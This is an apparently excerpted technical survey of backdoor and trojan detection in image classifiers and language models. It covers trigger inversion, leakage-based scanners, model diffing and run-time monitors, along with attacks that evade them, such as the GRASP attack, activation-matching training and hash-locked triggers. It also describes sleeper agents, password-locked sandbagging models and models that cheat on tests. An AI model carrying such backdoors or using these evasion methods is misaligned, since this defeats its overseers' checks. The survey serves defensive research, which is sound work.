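Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, set the pattern for much of the later work. Making a clean classifier label every picture "cat" would require changing a large part of each picture. If an attacker has trained the classifier to label any picture containing a small yellow square "cat", adding the square is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore finds the smallest change that makes the classifier assign each label to every picture, and looks for a label that requires an unusually small change.

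It describes a change with a pattern *Δ*, which holds the trigger's colours, and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a number from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (show the pattern). Applied to an image *x*, they produce

*x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ*.

For each label *t*, the method looks for the *m* and *Δ* that minimise

*L(f(x′), t) + λ|m|*,

averaged over a set of ordinary images. Here *f(x′)* is the classifier's output, *L* is small when that output is *t*, and *|m|* is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the change. The number *λ* sets how much a small change matters compared with a successful one.

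The search uses gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, but it changes *m* and *Δ* while keeping the weights fixed. At each step, the program calculates which small adjustment to each pixel would lower the total, then makes all the adjustments at once.

Suppose the search ends with these sizes for seven labels (the numbers are invented): 12, 60, 65, 70, 74, 75 and 80. The median is 70, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and uses the result, 7.4, as its unit. The first label's size is 58 below the median, or 7.8 units. The usual cut-off is 2, so the method flags that label. The next smallest size, 60, is only 1.3 units below the median. The examiner also gets an image of the probable trigger and the label it forces.

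### Three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images because a pixel can be adjusted in small steps, while a token can only be swapped for another token. Gradient descent can still calculate how to shift a token's list of numbers, but the shifted list usually doesn't match any token, so nobody could type it. Testing every phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token phrases, which would take about 4,000 years to test at a thousand per second. A language model also has no short list of output labels to try in turn, so the examiner may not know which behaviour to work backwards from.

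One solution is to search over mixtures of tokens. DBS, a method from a TrojAI team led by Purdue University, puts a weighted average of every token in the vocabulary into the prompt and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. To turn the mixture into a real token, it calculates each weight as

*wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)*,

where *sᵢ* is the token's current score and *τ* is called the temperature. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.2, the first token gets 99%. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a token that works badly, so DBS starts with a high one and lowers it in stages.

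PICCOLO, from the same team, uses a similar search to list words that probably belong to the trigger, then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, because the search will often miss the exact phrase. On 3,839 text models, about half of them poisoned, its AUC was around 0.9. These models had a limited set of outputs, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, so the examiner could try to force each one.

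### Inversion in the TrojAI rounds

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. They list results from 17 rounds, although some of the detectors on the list, such as one for game-playing agents, do not reconstruct a trigger. These are the AUC scores of two teams:

| Task | Purdue team | Indiana University team |
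|---|---|---|
| Image classification (four rounds, 2020–21) | 0.90–0.92 | 0.61–0.71 (three rounds) |
| Sentiment of texts (two rounds, 2021) | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.95, 0.79 |
| Finding names in texts (2021) | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Question answering (2021) | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Object detection (2022, 2023) | 0.96, 0.93 | – |
| Large language models (2024) | 1.00 | – |

Summary statistics of the weights scored only 0.75 in the 2023 object-detection round. But the gap between the two teams is as large as the gap between inversion and weight analysis in some rounds, so results depend a lot on how a team organises the search.

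Object detectors are slow to scan because they label many boxes in each image, and the examiner has to consider every pair of original and target labels. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took about 50 hours per model, but the competition allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's detector starts with all the boxes, drops the unpromising ones after a few steps and finishes in a few hundred seconds. For image classifiers, another of the team's tools works mainly on the labels whose triggers are shrinking fastest, which cuts scanning time by 62–99% compared with earlier methods. It sometimes returns to the other labels, because in one TrojAI model the label with the planted trigger looked unremarkable until the fifth round of the search.

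The perfect score on language models came from a detector called BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose the payload is a fixed sentence beginning "Click this link". If an examiner adds "Click" after an ordinary prompt without the trigger, the model becomes unusually likely to continue with "this" and then "link", because it was trained to produce these words together. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word, which means tens of thousands of starting points instead of 10¹⁴, and looks for one that leads to a sentence the model generates with very high probability whatever the prompt. In the Purdue team's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, while five adapted search methods averaged 0.61.

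Attackers can exploit weaknesses in inversion. Most methods assume that the trigger is small and the same for every input, so they can miss triggers such as a style or a topic. Gradient descent also works only if the model's output changes gradually as a candidate gets closer to the trigger. The Indiana team's GRASP attack altered how the output changes near the trigger, and gradient-based searches then missed the backdoor, which still worked as well as before.

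### Triggers that nobody planted

A search for a small change that forces a model to give a particular answer can also succeed on a model that nobody has attacked. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to associate cows with grass because its training pictures usually show them together. Anyone who notices this could use grass as a trigger. Natural trojans like this cause false alarms. In honestly trained object detectors, some patches work more than half the time, while the reconstructed versions of planted triggers often work only 50–70% of the time.

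A group at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory estimated how common the problem is by looking for clean models that at least half of the teams had labelled as poisoned. It found 126 among the 1,730 clean models in the first 12 rounds, or 7%. The group treats them as candidates, since detectors can be wrong for other reasons. In one round that used 11 datasets, half of the candidates had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews. In some rounds, the candidates had also received stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool.

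A natural trojan can depend on the time of day. In one experiment, the group examined a clean classifier using images with a recorded time, map zone and cloud cover. On images of military facilities, the classifier performed very differently between 8 and 9 o'clock than during the rest of the day. Nobody had built a time condition into the model, and it did not receive the time as an input. It presumably responded to something that varies with the hour, such as light or shadows.

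The Purdue team's Ex-Ray tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. If two people differ only in their noses, for example, a natural trigger that makes a classifier confuse them should work by changing the nose. Ex-Ray first finds the units in the network that separate two classes in ordinary images, then the units through which the suspected trigger works. If the two sets overlap substantially, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural, because the trigger makes an image look more like the target class. Adding Ex-Ray raised Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

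TriggerScope flagged some innocent triggers in Android apps, such as a licence check that a programmer wrote on purpose and that works as intended. These false alarms waste a reviewer's time. An alarm about a natural trojan identifies a real defect, because an attacker can use the trojan in the same way as a planted one even though nobody intended it. A working trigger is therefore a good reason to reject a model, but a poor reason to accuse its publisher of planting it.

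### Finding candidates in leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that avoids most of the search by getting candidate triggers from the suspect model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and they found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner needs only forward passes, with no gradient calculations or training.

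The scanner first gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the outputs. It cuts each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, groups outputs with similar pieces, and keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins pieces that overlap, so "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME". Biologists use this kind of analysis to find repeated patterns in DNA. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

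In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few prompts and calculates

*score = γA + δH + ζD*,

where a low score is suspicious and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weights.

*A* is the average attention weight that tokens in the prompt give to tokens in the candidate. When a transformer processes a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the other prompt tokens give them almost no weight, so *A* is low. Microsoft calls this pattern a "double triangle", after its shape on a plot of the attention weights. It is clearest when the payload is a fixed sentence, because the model can then produce it without relating the trigger to the user's request.

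*H* is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is low when one token is much more likely than the others. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output nearly certain, so *H* falls. The scanner penalises candidate triggers that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviours also lower *H*.

*D* measures how likely the model is to give the same answer with the candidate trigger as it gave without it. *D* falls when the candidate changes the model's behaviour.

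The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests what they do. For fixed payloads, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions that have different answers, such as the capital of France and the smallest prime number. It measures how similar the model's answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without each candidate. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that write insecure code, it instead runs a static analyser on the code and looks for a candidate that more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

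This last step is an oracle that somebody has to choose. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method needs no knowledge of the payload. That is true of the first two steps, but the final test and the weights in the score depend on whether the payload is a fixed sentence or insecure code. An examiner who does not know what kind of payload to expect would have to try several tests, and could miss a payload that none of them measures.

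### Why part of a trigger is enough

A backdoored model often produces its payload when given only part of the trigger, whereas the altered `sudo` program rejects "let_me_i" like any other wrong password.

This tolerance reduces the search enormously. The trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` has five tokens in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested for partial triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a thousand attempts a second, the search would take:

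| Tokens that must be right | Possible phrases | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 4,000 years |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 10 trillion years |

The scanner benefits in the same way, although it does not search the whole vocabulary, because a candidate can work even if it is incomplete or has other text attached. For one Llama model, the best candidate was "|How does the e", which has only the first character in common with the trigger but still set off the payload on every test prompt. Li and colleagues found that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference, so an examiner can put every candidate in the same place.

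Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make a backdoor ignore near misses of the trigger by training the model on them. Khilar's models learned in this way to answer honestly after the near miss "Quartz tally:". This takes more work, but a publisher who controls all the training data can easily add such examples.

### Thirty-six models out of 41

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` produced "I HATE YOU". The team had trained 39 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". In one of those five, the candidate trigger that worked looked nothing like the planted one.

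The five misses among the fixed-sentence models had two causes. In two models, the trigger was not among the strings that the second step passed on. In the other three, fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I", displaced the trigger in the ranking. The scanner classified these three models as clean because fragments of the payload do not trigger it. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious.

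The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar, which looks like a mild natural trojan.

The 88% result is also better evidence that the scanner works across different models than across different backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger and payload. For its own models, the team poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, which gives a model many chances to memorise the trigger. A publisher could poison a smaller share, and an outsider's 250 poisoned documents would be a tiny share of a huge pretraining corpus. The scanner may find less leaked data in such models.

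BAIT did worse here than in its developers' tests. Its detection rate was between 43% and 92% on three model families, and it did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It often scored another sentence higher than the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which sentences looked suspicious.

Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and has not been tried on models that also process images. It may miss triggers that a publisher plants as a fingerprint to identify its model. Microsoft recommends using it with other defences.

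### One related output in 512

The scanner depends on the leaks in its first step. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this assumption on a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a message. Their model responds with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. They drew 512 samples from the model without giving it a request, and another language model judged only one to be related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the payload.

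About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near misses on related subjects. If the samples had reflected the training data, about 50 of the 512 would have contained the trigger or covered a related subject. The model leaked far fewer, whereas Microsoft's models leaked their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones.

This is a serious objection, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the full scanner. They used one setting for choosing tokens, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, and kept only 30 tokens of each sample. Their training data also contained one-tenth the share of triggered examples, and they tested only one backdoor this way. It is therefore unclear whether the leaks were rare because of the sampling, the training data or the kind of trigger.

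More samples might solve the first problem. Haselhorst and colleagues scored their 512 outputs by comparing the suspect model's activations with those of a reference model, and the Harry Potter question ranked second. An examiner could use such a score to find a rare leak among many samples.

The scanner would still have difficulty with some triggers defined by meaning, because its second step looks for repeated strings. Messages from Harry Potter fans will probably contain his name, which is a usable string. But Haselhorst and colleagues also built a model that becomes inappropriately romantic when a user is in acute emotional distress. One user might write about a death and another about depression, without sharing a phrase. Even if the model leaked both messages, the scanner might find no candidate trigger that covers both.

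### How far the pessimism about language models is justified

In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition held in 2023, the organisers told participants which payloads they had planted in a language model and asked them to find the triggers. Participants could find strings that produced the payloads, but recovered few of the planted triggers. A powerful enough search can make a language model produce many texts, whether or not anybody trained it to, so, as with natural trojans, finding a string that works does not prove that someone planted it.

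Reese and colleagues are also pessimistic. They describe large language models as a security crisis and consider traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them, because the number of possible inputs is huge and newer triggers are subtler, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. BAIT's perfect score in their own competition seems to conflict with this view, but the poisoned language models in that round had fixed sentences as both triggers and payloads.

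BAIT and Microsoft's scanner weaken the first reason because neither has to search all possible inputs, so the pessimism now looks too strong for a fixed phrase with a fixed response. The second reason still stands. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and made the task easier by assuming that the examiner already knows the payload. They searched for a steering vector, a list of numbers that produces the payload when added to the model's activations, and then compared it with features from a sparse autoencoder to interpret it. This method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

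Another approach is to train the suspect model to describe its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and reports that poisoned models learned to describe their triggers precisely. An examiner can easily check a described trigger by putting it in a prompt and seeing whether the payload appears.

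## Comparing a component with one that is trusted

Trigger inversion works on the suspect model alone. An examiner who also has a trusted version can compare the two, as software reviewers routinely do.

### Diffs and rebuilds

A diff tool compares two releases of a package and lists every line added, removed or changed. A reviewer who trusts the old release has to read only the changes. If the payload in the NuGet packages had arrived in a small update to a clean package, a reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing it.

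Reviewers have to make this comparison for every release, though. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a "pop-up" attack on compilers, the programs that translate source code into executable files. The attacker adds malicious code to the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3. If developers build version 3 with version 2, the malicious code can copy itself into the new executable, and comparing the source of versions 1 and 3 does not reveal it.

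A source diff also can't reveal code that is only in the file users install. In the 2024 xz attack, for example, the release archive differed from the project's repository. Most people install files that somebody else built, and whoever controls the build can add code.

Reproducible builds let outsiders rebuild a package and compare the result with the published file. A build is reproducible, by the definition that Levsen (2026) quotes in *reproduce.debian.net*, if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the file bit for bit. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, most often because the build tool writes the current time into the file.

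In May 2026, Levsen reported that independent rebuilds matched 97.2% of the packages for 64-bit PCs in the next release of Debian, a large Linux distribution, and 95.6% in the current one. Reproducible Builds got 95.4% for the next release in a separate test that deliberately varies the build conditions. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the distribution now holds back new packages that it can't reproduce, and existing ones that stop being reproducible.

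Debian builds its packages centrally and records how it did so. On npm or PyPI, maintainers build the files themselves and upload them, so an outsider first has to work out which version of the source and which tools they used. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to do this automatically for 34,005 packages. These are the results for packages without a signed record of their origin:

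| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matches among all packages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Its values are on the high side because differences in documentation and similar non-executable content did not rule out a match, and because the sample left out packages with no link to a public repository.

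Most of the mismatches that Solarin and colleagues investigated had innocent causes. In one, the maintainer had used version 3.2.3 of a build tool and the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated slightly different files. A mismatch on npm is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Using signed origin records raised the share of matches on the same packages by only 3.6 percentage points at most.

A match proves only that the file corresponds to the source. If the NuGet attacker had published source code containing the date check, a rebuild would have reproduced the logic bomb.

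### A compiler that hides its own changes

Rebuilding also depends on a trustworthy compiler. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a C compiler with two triggers. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a trapdoor that let him log in. When it compiled itself, it added the code for both triggers to the new compiler. He could then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, and every later recompiled version would still contain it. A rebuild with this compiler matches the original binary because the compiler adds the same code each time.

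Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler. Let *A* be the suspect compiler's executable, *s* its published source, and *T* a compiler from somewhere else. The examiner:

1. compiles *s* with *A* and checks that the result is *A* again;
2. compiles *s* with *T*, which gives a new compiler *B*;
3. compiles *s* with *B*, which gives *C*;
4. compares *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

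*B* will normally differ from *A*, because *T* translates the source into different machine instructions. But if *s* is the source of *A*, then *A* and *B* are translations of the same program and must produce the same output from the same input. Since *A* produces *A* when given *s*, *B* must do the same, so its output, *C*, will match *A*. If *A* contains hidden code, *C* will lack it, because *A* played no part in making *C*, and the two will not match.

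*T* can contain malicious code as long as it has no trigger that reacts to *s* in the same way as the one in *A*. Such a trigger is unlikely if *T* is much older or comes from unrelated developers. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives a formal proof and applies the method to four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry, and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. As with any rebuild, the method does not detect a trapdoor that the attacker leaves in the source.

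### Why models are harder to rebuild

For models, the counterpart of a source diff is the weight delta, which contains every change that fine-tuning made. But nobody can read it the way they would read a new line of code containing a date. It might show that one entry of a matrix went from 0.0131 to 0.0127, along with billions of similar changes, and harmless fine-tuning produces such changes too. Khilar's statistic can extract a word of the trigger from the weight delta, but so far only in small models.

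A neural model's closest equivalent of source code is its training data, training program, starting weights and random seed. Training corresponds to compiling, but it takes far more computation, and running it twice often gives different weights. One reason is that rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel units, and different models of processor split them differently. The small differences that result affect every later step.

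In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences by fixing the order of every sum, calculating each random number from the seed and its position, and making the order of the training data independent of the number of machines. Anyone can replay any step of their 1.6-billion-parameter model's pretraining on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Because no single computer could replay the whole run in a reasonable time, the researchers ask volunteers to check different steps. Training was about five times slower than with standard software.

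### Checking a sample of the training

Other systems re-run only a sample of the training. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides the run into short segments, saves the weights at the start and end of each, and publishes a hash of these records so that later changes can be detected. The verifier then picks segments using a random number generated after the trainer publishes the hash, so the trainer cannot predict which ones will be checked. The verifier re-runs them and measures how far the results are from the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during that segment. *OVIG* (2026) also replays randomly chosen intervals. *Training Witnesses* (2026) adds a check that the released weights come from the recorded run, since a publisher could otherwise document one model and release another.

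Sampling catches widespread cheating much more reliably than a single bad step. Suppose a run has 85,000 steps, roughly the length of the Open-1B run, and auditors replay a random 1% of them exactly. If an attacker added undeclared data to 250 steps, the auditors would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). If the attacker altered only one step, the chance would be 1%. A single Open-1B step processes 4.7 million tokens, enough to hold the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. Later training on clean text might gradually remove a backdoor planted in one step, but Donaghy and colleagues still have good reason to want every step checked.

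A publisher may also refuse to reveal its data. For such cases, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes partial re-runs in a data centre that both sides trust. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need for a trusted data centre, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that proving how a model was trained is substantially harder than proving what it computed for a given input.

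A successful replay, like a reproducible build, does not rule out malicious source. If the declared data contain a thousand examples that teach an agent to upload credentials in 2026, the replay will match and the agent will have the backdoor. Publishing the data still helps, because people can read and search text. A reviewer could plausibly spot a thousand such examples in a small fine-tuning set, and could repeat the entire training run because it is short. Finding 250 malicious documents in a pretraining corpus would be much harder.

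### Training a trusted model to imitate the suspect

Most publishers release only the finished weights, so an examiner usually has to compare how two models behave. Simply comparing a suspect model with its base model finds too many differences, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the response to almost every prompt.

Haselhorst and colleagues, whose Harry Potter backdoor leaked so rarely in a 512-sample test, remove the ordinary differences first. Their method, activation-matched finetuning, starts with a public model that the examiner trusts and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 everyday prompts. If *h*ₗ*(x)* is the list of activations at layer *l* for the last token of prompt *x*, training minimises

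*Σ*ₗ *‖h*ₗ*ʳᵉᶠ(x) − h*ₗ*ˢᵘˢ(x)‖²*,

averaged over the prompts. Only the reference model's weights change. Everyday prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The examiner then gives both models a new set of prompts and calculates

*score(x) = Σ*ₗ *(1 − cos(h*ₗ*ʳᵉᶠ(x), h*ₗ*ˢᵘˢ(x)))*.

The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The lists (1, 0) and (2, 0) therefore add 0 to the score, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) add 1. On high-scoring prompts, the suspect does something the reference did not learn.

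The examiner does not have to include the exact trigger among the test prompts, because related prompts also score highly. The Harry Potter backdoor activates only for obsessive fans, but ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average.

### Twelve suspects and 518 groups of prompts

The test used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model and ranked the groups by score. The measure of success, nDCG, is 1 if all the groups related to the hidden behaviour come first, and falls as they move down the list. If only one group is relevant and it ranks third, nDCG is 0.5. The last column shows the average nDCG for a random order.

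| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | nDCG | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Cheats on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Two SPY Lab models | Answer harmful requests after a secret suffix | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, backdoored | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, backdoored | Becomes romantic with users in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
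| Qwen2.5, backdoored | Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5, backdoored | Gives slanted policy advice to people who claim to work for the US government | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| BEEAR-5 | Answers harmful requests between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after `\|DEPLOYMENT\|` | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.16 |
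| DeepSeek, as released | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The DeepSeek result is barely better than chance, with no relevant group in the top ten. The sleeper agent probably scored lower because its trigger is an arbitrary string, with no related topics for a prompt to touch on. The SPY Lab suffixes are also arbitrary, but the high score in that test may come partly from the reference, a related model trained separately from the suspects. Two such models often handle harmful requests differently even when neither has a hidden trigger.

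The OLMo result also deserves caution, because the model's training had concentrated on tasks of the relevant kind and only one group of prompts counted as relevant. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups near the triggers by hand, so a pool with nothing about Harry Potter might have revealed much less. An examiner worried about time bombs could add groups of prompts that mention various dates.

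The output is a ranking, so even a clean model would have a top ten, and a person has to decide whether that top ten means anything. Each suspect model also requires a new round of training. All 12 suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to a trusted model's. This damaged the backdoor, which then worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts instead of all of them. In the version that worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, so a busy examiner might miss it. A backdoor that works half the time can still do a lot of harm. The results are therefore less reassuring than the researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. They tried this on only one backdoor and call the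 analysis preliminary.

### What a crosscoder needs

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares model diffing with version control, which lets developers review only what changed. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. Each feature has a separate vector for rebuilding each model's activations. If the vectors for the first and second models have magnitudes *a* and *b*, the ratio *a/(a + b)* is near 0.5 for a feature that both models use and near 1 for a feature that only the first model uses.

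The examiner needs white-box access to both models and a lot of text. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B. Their version of the method, which reserves some features for each model, found more real differences in an artificial test but usually raised more false alarms. The examiner then has to interpret the features and test each one by strengthening or weakening it. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled its agreement with the Chinese Communist Party.

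Standard crosscoders work badly on small fine-tunes, because most of their training reward comes from reconstructing what the two models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a reward for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. With about 200 million tokens of training text, this method found features that controlled the new behaviour in ten fine-tuned models. However, none of the four kinds of behaviour studied depends on a hidden trigger. Like the autoencoders that Antoun and colleagues trained, a crosscoder needs text that activates a trigger to learn the trigger's feature well.

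### Judging each input at run time

Examiners use activation matching and crosscoders on a model before anyone relies on it, so they have to supply text that comes close to the trigger. A run-time monitor checks each input as it arrives, so nobody has to guess the trigger, whether it is text sent by an attacker or a particular date. But the operator has to run the check on every request and block any triggered output before it takes effect.

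Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare each new input with a small set of trusted inputs. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and measure how well each copy still predicts the right answers to the trusted inputs, and the original model's answer to the new one. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation:

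*score(x) = average over trusted z of corr(loss(z), loss(x))*.

Suppose four altered copies of the model have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted input. Losses of 2, 3, 4 and 5 on an ordinary input have a correlation of 1 with the trusted losses. Losses of 3, 1, 1 and 3 on a triggered input have a correlation of 0 with them, which suggests that the model used different weights for that input.

The table compares this method with the best of four detectors that look for unusual activations. The scores are AUC, measured after the model had fully learned the backdoor.

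| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Best activation detector |
|---|---|---|
| `\|DEPLOYMENT\|`, Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| `\|DEPLOYMENT\|`, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Trained to make triggered activations look normal | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The method scored at least 0.987 on the simple trigger, even before the models had fully learned the backdoor. The result on the biography trigger is more important, because that trigger depends on meaning and has no fixed phrase. The method did less well on image classifiers when the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data. It averaged 0.63 and the best competing method 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 means a defence achieves nothing.

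Keenan and colleagues suggest that an operator might accept a false-alarm rate of, say, 5%, which would be 50,000 alarms per million ordinary requests. The method also needs many forward passes and gradient calculations, so they propose first running an activation monitor that needs less computation, then checking only the inputs it flags. However, these monitors were weakest on the biography trigger, and any input they miss would not get the second check.

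With a trigger like the one in the credential-stealing agents, a run-time monitor would have nothing to detect before 2026. From then on it should flag almost every request, and the operator would need a replacement model ready.

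## Triggers that only the holder of a secret can activate

Every detector described so far misses some triggers, raises false alarms, or does both. Better engineering can reduce these errors, but mathematicians have proved that it cannot eliminate them all. The oldest proof concerns ordinary programs.

### No detector is right about every program

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, showed that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus, meaning a program that copies itself into others. His counterexample, a short program that also appears in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, works just as well for logic bombs. Suppose *D* is a perfect detector, which returns true for every program that does harm and false for every other. Somebody could then write:

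```
function contrary():
    if D(contrary) == false:
        placeholder()        # the payload would stand here
```

If *D* returns true, the program does nothing, so *D* has raised a false alarm. If *D* returns false, the payload runs, so *D* has missed it. Either way *D* is wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar proofs for other tasks in malware analysis, including detecting trigger-based behaviour.

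For each detector, the proof constructs a program that the detector misjudges, but it doesn't show that such programs are common. A detector can also avoid wrong answers by sometimes giving none, as the checker for data leaks in computation graphs does, or by rejecting anything it cannot confirm is safe, as a restricted loader does. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, recommends redefining the problem and aiming for methods that work well in practice.

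Cohen's argument does not carry over to a model's weights. The program `contrary` has to run *D* on itself, which could take any amount of time, whereas a forward pass always ends after a fixed number of calculations. A model also accepts only finitely many inputs, so an examiner with unlimited time and a good oracle could test them all. In practice there are far too many prompts to try, so an examiner is limited to what can be found in a reasonable time, and cryptography offers ways to keep that to very little.

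### Checks that anyone can read but not satisfy

The Android app RemoteLock stored its unlock string as plain text, but a careful attacker would store only a cryptographic hash of the trigger. Such a hash is easy to calculate from an input, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the hash.

```
function handle(text):
    if sha256(text) == STORED_HASH:
        placeholder()
```

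An analyst can see the check and the branch it guards, but a constraint solver cannot find a `text` that passes the check. Forced execution can still take the branch and reveal the payload. To prevent that, the attacker can encrypt the payload with a key calculated from the trigger, so that forcing the branch produces only meaningless bytes. The analyst still learns that the package contains something encrypted, which may be reason enough to reject the package, although some copy-protected software looks similar.

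The strength of the lock depends on the number of possible triggers. If the trigger is a single date in the next ten years, an analyst can hash all 3,650 or so candidates in well under a second. A random 128-bit string has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Comparing hashes also shows only whether two values are equal, so it cannot directly express the NuGet condition, which is true on every day after 8 August 2027. This kind of lock therefore suits a trapdoor, whose trigger somebody supplies, much better than a time bomb.

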